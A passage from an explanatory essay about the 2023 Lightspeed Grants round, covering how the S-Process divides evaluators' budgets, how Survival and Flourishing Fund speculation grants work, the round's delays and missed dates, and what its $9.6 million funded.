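The refund shrinks to a quarter of its size each time. After a few more cycles, A has almost exactly $80,000, and B and C have $60,000 each.

Refunds can also prevent donor chicken. If Alice and Bob each offered their shared favourite project the full $100,000, each would get $50,000 back, which is the split GiveWell recommended. Neither would have to guess what the other will do, and the project couldn't go unfunded when both want to fund it.

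The method still depends on evaluators being honest about what they want to fund. In the first example, the first evaluator might guess that the second will pay for A, and so put all $100,000 into B. A still gets $60,000, now entirely from the second evaluator, but B gets $100,000 instead of $70,000, and C gets only $40,000. If both evaluators try this, the standoff returns and A gets nothing.

Habryka told Chen that donors should check whether evaluators were holding back support for a project because they expected someone else to fund it, and that this was one reason for letting donors decide last. The check works only if donors can tell a tactical low rating from an honest one, which is difficult because experts often disagree about the same project. In the announcement, he described the method's assumptions as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible."

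### Why one enthusiastic evaluator is enough

The software counts overlapping dollars once, so a project gets the largest amount that any single evaluator would give it. If one evaluator wants to give a project $60,000 and another wants to give it $20,000, they split the first $20,000 evenly and the first evaluator pays the other $40,000 alone. The project would also get $60,000 if both evaluators wanted to give it that much, but the first evaluator would then pay $30,000 instead of $50,000 and have more left for other projects.

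The ARM Fund averages its reviewers' scores, so a project with scores of 5, 1 and 0 would average 2 and miss the threshold. Under the S-Process, the person who gave it a 5 could fund it alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) states that the system is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that excite everyone. Fast Grants chose projects in much the same way. A project that every evaluator considers fairly good can go unfunded if it ranks low on all their lists and the budgets run out first.

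An evaluator who thinks a project would do harm has little power to stop it. They can give it nothing, but the software treats that the same as giving nothing to a dull project. Otherwise they have to persuade the project's supporters or the donors. This is a serious limitation in AI safety, where people disagree about whether some projects reduce the danger or speed up the technology that causes it. One evaluator from an earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund round suggested allowing negative values, so that the other evaluators would at least see the objection.

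The same evaluator thought the curves rewarded applicants for asking for a lot of money. In that round, evaluators set the value of a project's first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and the curvature between the two. The default was a straight line. Suppose an evaluator with $110,000 values the first dollar equally at two projects, one of which could use $1 million and the other $100,000. Straight lines would give $100,000 to the larger project and only $10,000 to the smaller one, because the value of each additional dollar falls ten times as fast at the smaller project. Evaluators could bend the curves to correct for this, but this evaluator thought they hadn't corrected enough. The fund was planning to let evaluators draw any downward-sloping curve, which would make the correction easier.

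### A rival to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Commenters on the announcement were confused about how Lightspeed differed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn was the main donor to both, and both had five or six evaluators and used the S-Process on software that Lightcone had written. One commenter saw little difference apart from the faster answer. Habryka accepted that Lightspeed was a kind of spin-off and that the two were similar behind the scenes, but he expected applicants to find the experience quite different.

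Lightspeed differed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in some ways that mattered to applicants. Lightspeed took applications from anyone, while the fund made grants to existing charities and sent smaller projects without a host institution to a sister programme. None of Lightspeed's evaluators served in the fund's previous or next round. Since one enthusiastic evaluator was enough to get a project funded, applying to both gave a project about twice as many chances to find one.

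The two programmes ran at the same time in the second half of 2023 and had similar applicants, so they had to coordinate to avoid overfunding those who applied to both. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the fund took them into account when it set its own.

The rules for dividing money also differ, at least as the two organisations describe them. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the software lets evaluators take turns, each giving a small sum to whatever they currently value most. This produces the same result as refunds in the simple example above, but not always when evaluators rank a shared project differently. Suppose the first evaluator ranks A first, while the second prefers to put $40,000 into C before giving anything to A. If they take turns, the first has already given A $40,000 when the second starts funding it.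 They split the remaining $20,000, so the first pays $50,000 in total and the second $10,000. Under Lightspeed's rule, A is within both budgets, so each pays $30,000. Taking turns therefore gives evaluators a reason to rank a shared favourite lower than they really value it. Refunds remove much of that reason, although an evaluator can still gain by leaving the project out altogether.

Habryka wanted Tallinn and other donors to have several competing ways of distributing money. He had already changed the software and the evaluation process for Lightspeed, and he expected it to differ more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in later rounds, because Lightcone controlled all of Lightspeed's process and he had less control at the fund. He has since told Chen that he spent years trying and failing to fix the fund's application form, which makes people enter answers in several places. Chen,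 a past applicant, called it the most complicated application process he had ever seen. Habryka also criticised the fund for wanting every evaluator to read every application instead of letting evaluators specialise in subjects they know.

These examples support his case for a second programme, because someone who can't change an existing process can still show donors an alternative. But competition between two programmes with the same main donor doesn't by itself bring in more money, and it creates extra work for people who apply to both. To learn which method led to better grants, Tallinn would need to compare how the grants turned out years later, which is much harder than comparing how long the forms took to fill in.

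### Hepburn's objection

JJ Hepburn, who had applied several times to both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a fast round because he had never heard of anyone running it quickly. It also seemed to him to need every input before it could produce a result, so something small could delay the whole round. Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood the system, since both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund let individuals make grants on their own before the main round finished. He knew of no faster way to decide on a grant. Lightspeed relied on this option for its 14-day answer.

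Habryka's reply is a good defence of Lightspeed as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection to the main round. In the first example, the software can't calculate B's grant until the second evaluator has finished. B receives $70,000 if the second evaluator also funds A, because the first then gets a refund, and $40,000 otherwise. With five evaluators and hundreds of applications, one evaluator who finishes a week late can delay the final amounts for everyone.

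Lightspeed could have given some answers sooner if the donors had fixed the evaluators' budgets in advance. Refunds only add money, so a project would then have been sure of at least the amount that its keenest evaluator would give it from their original budget. Project A in the example could have heard about its $60,000 as soon as one evaluator had finished. But Lightspeed let donors change the budgets until the end, so applicants in the main round had to wait for the donors as well as the slowest evaluator. An applicant for a venture grant needed only one person's approval.

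## The two-week option: grants made by one person before the round ends

The people who could give this approval came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's existing speculation grants programme, in which one person can commit money from a personal budget without waiting for a round to finish. Lightspeed let them spend their budgets on its applicants. Habryka meant to set up a separate group for later rounds, but using the existing one was quicker.

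The programme started in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and $4 million, or roughly $200,000 each, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 it had about 40 people and $20 million, all of it Tallinn's. The fund calls these people Speculators, and Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses them. Some stay anonymous, but the public list includes Habryka and Critch, who designed the programme together, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

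### One person's yes

An applicant fills in the same form that enters them for the fund's next round. Any Speculator can then contact them and approve a grant. The Speculator is expected to tell the other Speculators but doesn't need their agreement. The form is no shorter for fast grants, because the next round will evaluate each grant after it is made. Unlike Fast Grants, which had a short form, this programme saves time by needing only one person to decide.

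The early grants show how much freedom that gives. The fund's first list has 24 grants totalling $1.7 million. Some are predictable for people worried about AI, such as two grants worth $340,000 together to a Language Model Safety Fund, but the list also includes $30,000 for a maths circle in Eugene, Oregon, and $20,000 for a Cave Exploration Society. A committee concerned with humanity's survival would probably not have chosen the last two, and the fund noted that speculation grants might not match its own long-term vision.

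### How a Speculator wins or loses budget

Each Speculator's choices are checked in the next round, and their budget is adjusted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of a Speculator who has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000.

When the round ends, the software works out how much its evaluators valued that $50,000. It measures value against the best dollar Tallinn gives in the whole round, which counts as 1. Every other dollar counts as 1 or less, so the $50,000 might be worth 33,000. The software adds up the values of all the speculation grants under review, and Tallinn decides how much budget to return to the Speculators as a group. Each then gets a share in proportion to the value of their grants:

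new budget = old budget − grant + value of grant × (total returned ÷ total value of all speculation grants)

If Tallinn returns three dollars for each unit of value, this Speculator gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and ends with $249,000. At that rate, the budget grows with any grant worth more than a third as much per dollar as the round's best grant.

How much a Speculator gets also depends on the other Speculators' grants. Suppose two Speculators each approve $50,000, and the evaluators value one grant at 40,000 and the other at 10,000. If Tallinn returns $100,000 in total, the first Speculator gets $80,000 and the second gets $20,000. If both grants had been valued at 40,000, each Speculator would have received $50,000, so the first gains $30,000 because the other chose a weaker grant.

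Speculators don't spend their own money, so they risk only influence and some reputation. If a Speculator also serves as an evaluator in the round, which is allowed, the software removes that person's ratings before valuing the grants they made.

Speculators can most reliably increase their budgets by predicting what the next round's evaluators will like. They can still back projects that the round is unlikely to value, but those who do so often will have less to spend. Their choices are therefore partly forecasts of the group's opinion, so individual and group judgement are less separate in the programme than they first appear. One critic worried that, if a grant's value can never fall below zero, a Speculator could gain by backing a project with a small chance of great success and a large chance of serious harm, even when every other Speculator had refused it.

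### When the round disagrees

The round's evaluators recommend a total for each organisation. If that total is *Z* and the organisation's speculation grant is *Y*, the fund gives it a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). The organisation therefore ends up with the larger of the two sums, and keeps its full speculation grant even if the evaluation is bad.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, received a $72,000 speculation grant in the second half of 2023. The round's evaluators then recommended $179,000 from Tallinn, which included the $72,000, so $107,000 was new money. If they would have recommended the same total without the speculation grant, its only effect was that AI Impacts got the first $72,000 sooner. The Future of Life Institute, the round's other funder, gave a separate $162,000.

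SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had already received $885,000 when the same round's panel of six recommended giving it $48,000. It kept the larger sum, which was about 18 times the panel's recommendation.

The real gap was smaller, because Lightspeed's evaluators had already recommended $297,818 for SERI MATS and the fund's evaluators set their own figure with that in mind. Together the two recommendations came to $345,818, or 39% of the speculation grant. More than one person may also have approved the $885,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) limited expedited funding to $200,000 per Speculator. Under that limit, five people would have had to approve the grant, though budgets had grown by 2023 and the limit may have changed. Outsiders can't check, because the fund's lists of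 grants don't include approvers' names.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the round's evaluators knew SERI MATS already had the money. In principle this shouldn't have affected their recommendation, which was meant to be the total an organisation should get, including what it had already received. But any total up to $885,000 would have left SERI MATS with the same amount. Apart from settling the Speculators' budgets, the evaluators had little reason to work out the right figure, and good reason to spend their time on applicants whose funding still depended on them. The low recommendation could mean that they thought the programme had too much money, or only that they had turned their attention to other applicants.

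Later rounds point towards the second explanation. In 2024 the programme, by then called MATS Research, had a speculation grant of $55,000 and received a recommendation of $639,000. In 2025 its speculation grant was $95,000 and the recommendation was $289,000. This is weak evidence about 2023, since the programme's needs and the evaluators could both have changed. A fairer test would hide the speculation grants from evaluators until they had finished their ratings.

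The same doubt applies to other large gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists an Australian National University lab with a speculation grant of $480,000 and a recommendation of $32,000. Speculators gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute more than the round recommended in both 2024 ($260,000 against $53,000) and 2025 ($235,000 against $85,000). But the group would not always have refused Speculators' largest grants. The largest of 2024, $1.12 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was well below the $1.62 million that the round went on to recommend.

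### From fast money to entry ticket

In 2022 a speculation grant was an optional extra for organisations that applied at least a week before the round's deadline. By 2024 it was also the usual way into the round. The fund guarantees consideration only to applicants with a speculation grant, and more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add other applications directly but rarely do.

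The change is clear in the size of the grants. The figures below come from adding up the fund's lists for 2023 and 2024 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The 2023 excess leaves out $1 million that Tallinn gave on his own to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Round | Recipients listed | Total speculation grants | Median grant | Grants above the round's recommendation | Total excess |
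|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 12 | $3.7 million | $262,500 | 7 | $1.7 million |
| 2024 | 71 | $4.8 million | $20,000 | 7 | $0.85 million |
| 2025 | 82 | $7.7 million | $40,000 | 7 | $0.59 million |

In 2024, 42 of the 71 grants were for $20,000 or less. That is too little to keep most organisations going for long, so Speculators were most likely using small grants to get applicants into the round. The Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists who cover AI, got $10,000 this way and then a recommendation of $520,000. The first grant came quickly, but the fellowship had to wait for the round to learn whether it would get the other $510,000.

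The smaller grants also explain why the excess fell while the total rose, since a $10,000 grant can't exceed a recommendation by much. The table therefore doesn't prove that Speculators had become better at predicting the evaluators. The 2024 and 2025 lists also omit speculation grants to organisations for which the round recommended no money.

Speculation grants still make up a large part of what the fund distributes, about 24% of the money associated with the 2024 round and 22% in 2025. Not all of the 2025 grants were quick, because recipients could get $0.88 million of the money only by raising matching donations.

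### Is it the fastest way to get a grant?

Habryka told Hepburn that he knew of no faster way to decide on a grant. He is not neutral, since he helped design the programme, approves grants in it and runs an organisation that has received them. But he knows the alternatives well, and it is hard to think of a simpler procedure than having one person decide.

The fund itself is more cautious about speed. It says a grant can come as soon as one week after the request, but it sets no deadline for an answer. In general advice updated in March 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund says most applicants hear within a few weeks to a month. That rough description is about the same as the median of 29 days that the Long-Term Future Fund measured in 2022 and early 2023. Fast Grants and the Future Fund had been quicker, but neither was an option for AI safety researchers by the summer of 2023.

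A Speculator also has a reason to wait, because budgets are limited and better applicants may turn up just before the round's deadline. The fund allows for this by letting Speculators approve grants for up to 14 days after the deadline. Applicants who get nothing are told only after those 14 days. Someone who applied to the 2026 main round on 1 March could have been approved in a week, but a rejection might not have come until after 6 May, more than two months later. Applicants with little savings may need to hear about a rejection just as urgently as an approval, so they can look for other work.

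Payment takes even longer. In its terms for the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to pay speculation grants between three weeks and three months after approval. For 2026 it says most organisations get the money within a month. Charities typically wait about 20 business days, but checks by the donor-advised fund (the charitable account holding the money) can add one to three months. Background checks on companies also take one to three months. A typical charity might therefore have its money about two months after applying, whereas Fast Grants paid Maguire in two weeks.

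The advantage over waiting for the full round is much larger. A round takes six to eight months from its announcement to its recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications to its 2026 main round on 22 April, planned to announce the results in September and expected to pay by the end of the year. An organisation that applied in April and would run out of money in July could survive on a speculation grant if the grant was large enough. Organisations that miss the deadline can still get a speculation grant at any time of year, and it guarantees them a place in the following round.

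Habryka's claim is therefore reasonable in the best case, when a Speculator already knows the applicant and likes the project. An applicant whom no Speculator knows could still be approved quickly, but the programme doesn't guarantee that a rejection will come quickly.

Many of the people who most need fast money can't apply until they find a fiscal sponsor, because the fund doesn't give grants to individuals without one. Researchers with two months' savings would have to spend some of that time finding a charity willing to take them on. Lightspeed offered sponsorship itself, so its applicants didn't have to find it elsewhere.

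## How the 2023 round ran: 600 applications and a missed date

Lightspeed had $5 million to give away and received about 600 applications. The form let applicants state a default amount and a maximum. The defaults added up to about $150 million and the maximums to about $350 million. That averages $250,000 and a little over $580,000 per application, but some very large requests pulled the averages up, so a typical applicant probably asked for less.

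Habryka gave these figures in a comment on *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, posted on 7 August 2023. Its author, an AI safety researcher, had started a project because a grant looked likely, but the grant fell through. For about six months, nobody the author asked had described the field as short of money, and the author seems to have learned of the shortage from another post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The author wanted grantmakers to occasionally publish a few lines on how much applicants had requested and how much the grantmakers expected to give. Habryka did this in his comment, and the author thanked him for an earlier Lightspeed update that had helped inspire the idea.

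Manifund, a site where selected people give away donors' money, also replied that it had received 60 requests in the past month, a tenth of what Lightspeed received in its 30-day window. Manifund could handle more requests by recruiting more people to give money away, whereas Lightspeed's five or so evaluators had to deal with whatever arrived. They had about 24 days between the deadline and the week Habryka had set aside for the donors to decide. Each evaluator had to assess five applications a day, weekends included, if they divided them equally, or 25 a day if everyone read everything. They could start on early applications in June, but many people wait until the last few days to apply.

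### What the 3% figure means

Lightspeed's $5 million budget covered about 3% of the $150 million requested. An applicant who received a rejection email with these totals concluded that only about 3% of applications could be funded, but that share depends on the size of the grants. With $5 million, Lightspeed could have made 20 grants of $250,000, which is 3% of 600 applications, or 100 grants of $50,000, which is 17%.

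The 3% figure is $5 million as a share of the default total requested, so it isn't comparable to the success rates of Fast Grants and the Future Fund, both about 4%, which counted applications. As a share of the maximum requests, $5 million is only 1.4%. The round eventually distributed about $10 million, or about 7% of the default total.

Habryka estimated that $15 million to $20 million in grants met the funding bar he had used at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. He guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. At that point he expected the round to distribute between $5 million and $10 million, which he called a quite small fraction of what was worth funding. By his own figures, that fraction could have been anywhere from a sixth ($5 million of $30 million) to two-thirds ($10 million of $15 million), so his description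 fits only the pessimistic end.

The estimate is Habryka's alone, and he was looking for more donors at the time. He was comparing the applications with a funding bar from earlier years, when money was easier to find. The Long-Term Future Fund had since raised its bar, so some of these grants might no longer have met it.

Even at the old bar, Habryka would have turned down most of the money requested. He thought that with more time he could find $20 million to $30 million in grants that met that bar, or 13% to 20% of the $150 million default total. A shortage of money therefore explains only some of the rejections, though applicants who compared that total with the $5 million budget could easily have thought it explained nearly all of them.

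JJ Hepburn, the applicant who had doubted that the S-Process could be quick, wants funders to end each round by telling everyone how much applicants requested and how much was paid out. He proposes this in thoughts on funding that accompany *Uncommon career advice*. Rejected applicants would then know that money was short, and some might become donors or fundraisers. Lightspeed's rejection email came close to this. It would have been more useful if it had also told applicants whether they had missed the bar or had cleared it but gone unfunded because money was short, since the first group should probably change their plans and the second should apply elsewhere.

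### The dates of the round

*Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* promised reliable answers in less than 60 days, and 60 days from the launch was 6 August. At least one applicant took that as the date for the main decisions.

| Date in 2023 | Days since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | 0 | Applications open |
| 6 July | 29 | Applications close |
| 20 July | 43 | The last 14-day answers fall due |
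| 29 July | 52 | An email tells over 200 people that venture granting has ended |
| 6 August | 60 | Main decisions fall due |
| 8 August | 62 | Lightspeed sends at least one decision email, probably a rejection |
| 14 August | 68 | New date for final decisions, given in the 29 July email |
| End of August | about 85 | Planned payment of the main grants |
| Later | | More money arrives, and Lightspeed reverses some rejections |

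Habryka's email of 29 July shows that he already expected to miss the 6 August date. He wrote that the evaluation would finish in two to three weeks, and gave 14 August as his best guess for the final decisions. At least the people on that list had the new estimate before 6 August.

### Rejections on time, approvals late

Habryka wrote in August that the vast majority of applicants had received a rejection on time, but that he could not yet confirm the grants. An email sent on 8 August was close enough to "around the start of August". Applicants who heard that day had waited 62 days if they applied on the first day, two days past the 60-day mark, and 33 days if they applied on the last.

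Lightspeed could send rejections first because the software gives nothing to a project that no evaluator rates highly, under any budget the donors are likely to choose. A project near the top of an evaluator's list may get $50,000, $100,000 or nothing, depending on how much money that evaluator directs, so its applicant has to wait for the donors to choose a budget.

The donors were also the main cause of the delay. Habryka had allowed them about a week to decide how much to give and how much each evaluator should direct, but now expected them to take about three. He had found this step hard to predict because Tallinn was hard to reach and his time was valuable. Habryka thought Tallinn had been busy with other last-minute opportunities. Habryka had also made administrative mistakes because of the number of applications, and the evaluators had to redo some of their figures and assess a few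 more projects. He thought these problems alone would have delayed the round by about four days.

If the donors' week was supposed to end on 6 August, two more weeks would put the approvals at about 20 August, or 24 August if the four days are added. Successful applicants would then have waited between 45 and 78 days for a decision. The approvals would have been 14 to 18 days late and would also have missed the revised date of 14 August.

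One applicant asked Habryka what would have had to change for the round to finish on time. The applicant thought a cap on applications would turn away some good ones, and spending less time on each would favour projects that are familiar or easy to explain. Adding evaluators would also be difficult, because good ones are hard to find and their time is valuable elsewhere. None of these changes would have made the donors decide sooner. Setting the evaluators' budgets in advance would have, but the donors would have had to give up their final say.

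While people waited, Habryka offered to tell them how likely they were to get a grant, and for some he put the chance above 95%. This was an easy way to reduce the harm from the delay. A researcher who hears "95%" in early August can turn down other work with little risk, although a landlord or a new employee may want something firmer. But he made the offer in a forum comment, and applicants who didn't see it may not have known they could ask.

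Habryka later recalled that decisions in the main round had generally arrived at the deadline or perhaps a week or two after it. Hepburn recalled that they had taken much longer than expected, though he still thought the round fairly quick. The dates fit Habryka's account better, at least for the main decisions. Hepburn may have had higher expectations, since he thought it unwise to name a fund after speed when other funders were failing at it.

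Hepburn nonetheless praised the round, although he judges funders mainly by lateness. He considers an answer after 35 days when the applicant expected 30 worse than one after 85 days when the applicant expected 90. Lightspeed did badly by that measure for anyone who got a grant. But he treats lateness as a stand-in for uncertainty, which he thinks is what really hurts applicants. He had had worse experiences with other funders, losing sleep while he waited for decisions and wondered when he could politely send another reminder. Lightspeed had given a clear date at the start, while others offered vague expectations, and he thought it had handled the delay very well.

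The round was not especially quick for a typical applicant. Even someone who applied on the last day and heard back on 8 August waited slightly longer than the Long-Term Future Fund's median of 29 days. Lightspeed's advantage was that few people should have waited much beyond 11 weeks, while the Long-Term Future Fund took far longer to answer some applicants. One of that fund's managers wrote in 2023 that, as far as they could tell, Lightspeed had delivered on its fast timeline. The manager doubted whether a new funder's early speed would last, which can't be judged from a single round.

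The later reversals complicate the claim that rejections were on time. Lightspeed sent the rejections before it knew how much money it would have, so each one depended partly on a guess about what donors would decide. When more money arrived, Lightspeed funded some of the applicants it had rejected in August, so their decision time ran until the second answer. They were presumably pleased to get a grant, but they might have taken other jobs by then.

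### Whether everyone heard within 14 days

More than 200 people, about a third of all applicants, ticked a box to allow fast venture grants alongside the normal evaluation. The announcement said to use the fast option only if a quick answer would help substantially, but also that opting in had no downside. Habryka recommended it to people who were unsure whether they would go ahead with their project, and to people with several applications for their secondary ones. The number who opted in is therefore poor evidence of how many applicants urgently needed money.

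Habryka later wrote that Lightspeed had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant. This is hard to accept in full, because everyone who had ticked the box was told in the email of 29 July that the time for venture granting was over and that any grant would come through the main round. If this was the first refusal people received, those who had applied on closing day heard after 23 days (nine days late), and those who had applied on the first day heard after 52 days (38 days late).

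Most likely, successful applicants heard quickly and many of the others heard nothing until late July. The applicants who got the email may already have had a quick rejection, but then there would have been little need to tell them that venture granting had ended. Habryka may also have been thinking of applicants who wanted only a fast answer and did not enter the main round.

With speculation grants, an approval can usually come much sooner than a rejection. To keep the 14-day promise, Lightspeed needed someone to close each unclaimed application on its fourteenth day.

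### A yes in a week and no money after two months

The applicant who questioned Habryka about the delay had used the fast option and received an answer within a week, but two months later the money still had not come. The comment must date from after 6 August, because the applicant also complained that the main grants were overdue. Habryka replied that most rejections had gone out but that the donors were still deciding, so the exchange was most likely in mid or late August. The applicant had probably applied in June, then.

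In this case, the decision took less than seven days and came at least a week early, but the money had still not arrived after about two months. Open Philanthropy took far longer to decide but typically paid individuals about three weeks after formal approval began. Anyone who needed the money, not just an answer, could have done about as well with a funder that took a month to decide and a month to pay.

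One case can't show how long other fast grantees waited, but Habryka did not treat it as unusual. He replied that the venture grant system was not yet fully set up, legally or financially, and that once it was, he expected to send money reliably within one or two days. Until then, he offered to advance money to any venture grantee who needed it, and he had already tried to offer this to people he thought it might help. The case also casts doubt on the plan to pay the main grants by the end of August. If approvals came around 20 August, Lightspeed had less than two weeks to pay them, and it had already failed to pay one fast grant in two months.

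The applicant was not in trouble, because they took grants for particular projects and did not rely on any single grant for their whole income. They thought reliability mattered more than speed, and suspected that a process designed for organisations would always serve individuals badly. A funder could pay people for separate projects, with enough extra to cover the risks of freelancing, or act more like an employer, with regular feedback and rolling payments.

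They also suggested bridge loans, which a grantee would repay when the grant arrived. A lender could run the scheme as a charity or charge grantmakers a fee. To use invented numbers, if a $40,000 grant arrives 60 days after approval, lending the whole sum at 8% a year costs about $530 in interest. Lending before approval is riskier. If the applicant has a 95% chance of getting the grant and could repay nothing without it, the lender should expect to lose $2,000. So a loan is a good remedy for slow payment but costs more when the decision itself is slow. Habryka liked the idea and thought venture grants were in some sense an attempt at the same thing.

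### Lost emails and locked forms

Emmanuel Nnadi had applied for money to monitor wastewater in places without a central sewage system, such as parts of Nigeria. He received the 29 July email giving 14 August as the expected decision date, then heard nothing for several months. He assumed Lightspeed had rejected him but wasn't sure, so he asked under the announcement. Habryka checked the records, found that an email sent on 8 August had bounced, apologised and sent him the contents privately. Lightspeed had made its decision roughly on time, but nobody had followed up on the bounced email.

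Applicants also had trouble editing their forms. Lightspeed kept applications in Airtable, an online database, and sent each applicant a link for changing their answers and checking the progress of the evaluation. The link worked smoothly at first, but Habryka then found that applicants could see who else had access, and therefore who else was applying. He fixed this by making people request access and approving each request by hand. One person trying to make last-minute changes had to open an Airtable account, follow the link again, request access and wait, and wondered whether this was a bug. Once in, they found no save button and had to reopen the form to check that their changes had been saved. Habryka admitted that the confirmation email should have explained the procedure. The same link might have shown Nnadi that his application was no longer under review, if he had known to look.

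## What the $9.6 million paid for

Lightspeed did not publish its own list of grants. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced them with the results of its parallel round, giving them a column in its table for the second half of 2023. The column has 95 lines totaling $9,623,415. It covers only Tallinn's money, so the total excludes anything other donors gave.

Lightspeed made 95 grants from about 600 applications, a success rate of 16%. That is four times the rate at Fast Grants or the Future Fund's open call, and well above the 3% that one rejected applicant had estimated.

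Most of the grants were small, with a median of $54,900. The mean was about $101,000, roughly half the size of the average Fast Grant. The ten largest grants made up 37% of the money, while the 25 grants of $20,000 or less made up under 3%. Five grants were below the $5,000 minimum request, including two of $1,000. The largest grant, $493,000, was less than a tenth of the $5 million maximum and went to Orthogonal, a small group doing theoretical research on AI safety.

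### What kind of work Lightspeed funded

The table gives little detail about what the money was for. On 68 of the 95 lines, the receiving charity and the purpose both read "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". Those lines account for $4.68 million, or 49% of the total. The other 27 give the purpose as general support. That leaves only the names of the projects as a guide. Some are clear enough, such as a project on AI safety litigation, but it is hard to guess what Vinelight did with its $46,000. Sorting the lines by name gives a rough division:

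| Kind of work | Lines | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 33 | $4.07 million | $123,000 |
| Training, field-building and community | 27 | $2.18 million | $81,000 |
| Governance, law and advocacy | 15 | $1.88 million | $125,000 |
| Health and biotechnology | 4 | $0.19 million | $47,000 |
| Mixed or unclear | 16 | $1.30 million | $81,000 |

Someone else would categorize a few of these entries differently, which could move a couple of hundred thousand dollars between rows, but technical research would still be the largest category.

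Besides Orthogonal, the big technical grants went to FAR AI ($472,577), Palisade Research ($401,627), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research ($277,169), which tests them for deception. Individuals got much less. Seven people received money for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, in amounts from $1,000 to $88,900. Together they got about $413,000, less than FAR AI alone.

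In governance, the largest grant was $404,200 for the litigation project. The Legal Priorities Project, which does legal research on long-term risks, got $302,900, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got $226,500. Campaigns to stop AI development got 1.4% of the total. PauseAI, which wants a halt to work on the most powerful systems, received $20,000, and two individuals received $88,900 and $30,000 for work towards a moratorium. Tallinn, in a comment on *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, wrote that the top priority should be to "slow down the extinction race", and quickly, but he left the ranking of projects to the evaluators. Lawsuits and policy work might also slow AI down, so the 1.4% understates what Lightspeed spent towards that goal.

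Protecting against dangerous pathogens was one of Habryka's four priorities, but the only grant clearly for that purpose was $32,930 to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The parallel round recommended another $803,000 for SecureDNA and $548,000 for SecureBio, a similar organisation. Perhaps biosecurity groups mostly applied to that round, since many are established charities.

Lightspeed also funded projects outside Habryka's four areas, as he had expected. It gave $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition, $30,000 for a study of war strategy and $16,800 for work on science's replication crisis, the failure of many published findings to hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Even so, the evaluators often chose familiar applicants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* described seven model grants, and four of their recipients appear to be in the table. One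 of the four, the research podcast, got only $2,200.

### People and organisations

A person's name appears on 52 lines, which total $3.91 million and average about $75,000. The other 43 lines carry the name of an organisation or project, and they total $5.71 million and average about $133,000. Some of the people named applied on behalf of others. One received $187,500 for a conference on AI safety, and another received $13,700 for a training course in Oxford. Lightspeed therefore probably paid the salaries of well under 52 people.

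Lightcone gave itself nothing through Lightspeed, although the parallel round recommended $410,000 for it.

### The second tranche

Lightspeed awarded the money in two portions. The first was $5.67 million, a little over the advertised budget, and went to 68 of the 95 lines (not the same 68 that lack a stated purpose). The second was $3.95 million, with about half going to 27 new recipients and the rest to larger grants for 51 of the original 68.

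One would expect the S-Process to divide extra money this way, between projects the evaluators already supported and the next ones on their lists. Palisade's grant grew from $195,500 to $401,627. Epistea, a Czech organisation that supports research groups, went from $40,000 to $229,000. Eight recipients got exactly $1,000 more, too little to change their plans much. Another 17 got nothing extra, including PauseAI and the Campaign for Responsible AI, which had already received $250,000.

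The 27 new recipients probably include the applicants Lightspeed rejected in August and later funded. Without them, the success rate would have been 11%. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum, received a total of $405,000, about a fifth of the money for new recipients.

### Why Orthogonal was due more than its grant

The amounts in the column are recommendations. Several differ from what the recipient was due to be paid, mainly because some recipients already had speculation grants, which the fund deducted from later awards.

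Orthogonal's $493,000 consisted of $438,000 from the first tranche and $55,000 from the second. It also had a speculation grant of $275,000, and the parallel round recommended nothing further. The Survival and Flourishing Fund set the speculation grant against the second tranche but not the first:

amount due = first tranche + the larger of (speculation grant) and (second tranche + parallel round's recommendation)

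For Orthogonal this comes to $713,000 ($438,000 + $275,000), which is $220,000 more than the column shows. If the fund had offset the speculation grant against both tranches, Orthogonal would have been due $493,000.

Lightspeed's recommendations brought three other recipients no additional money. The $297,818 for SERI MATS all came from the second tranche, so the programme's $885,000 speculation grant already covered it. The same was true of $76,000 for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, and $22,125 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Including Orthogonal's $55,000, about $451,000 of the $9.62 million led to no further payment. The remaining $9.17 million is a better figure for what Lightspeed added to recipients' accounts, if every grant went through.

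Some of the grants may not have been paid. The fund's 2023 table lists the amounts it meant to grant but does not record payments. In its lists for 2024 and 2025, the fund warned that some grants might not happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalise.

### How much of the money was new

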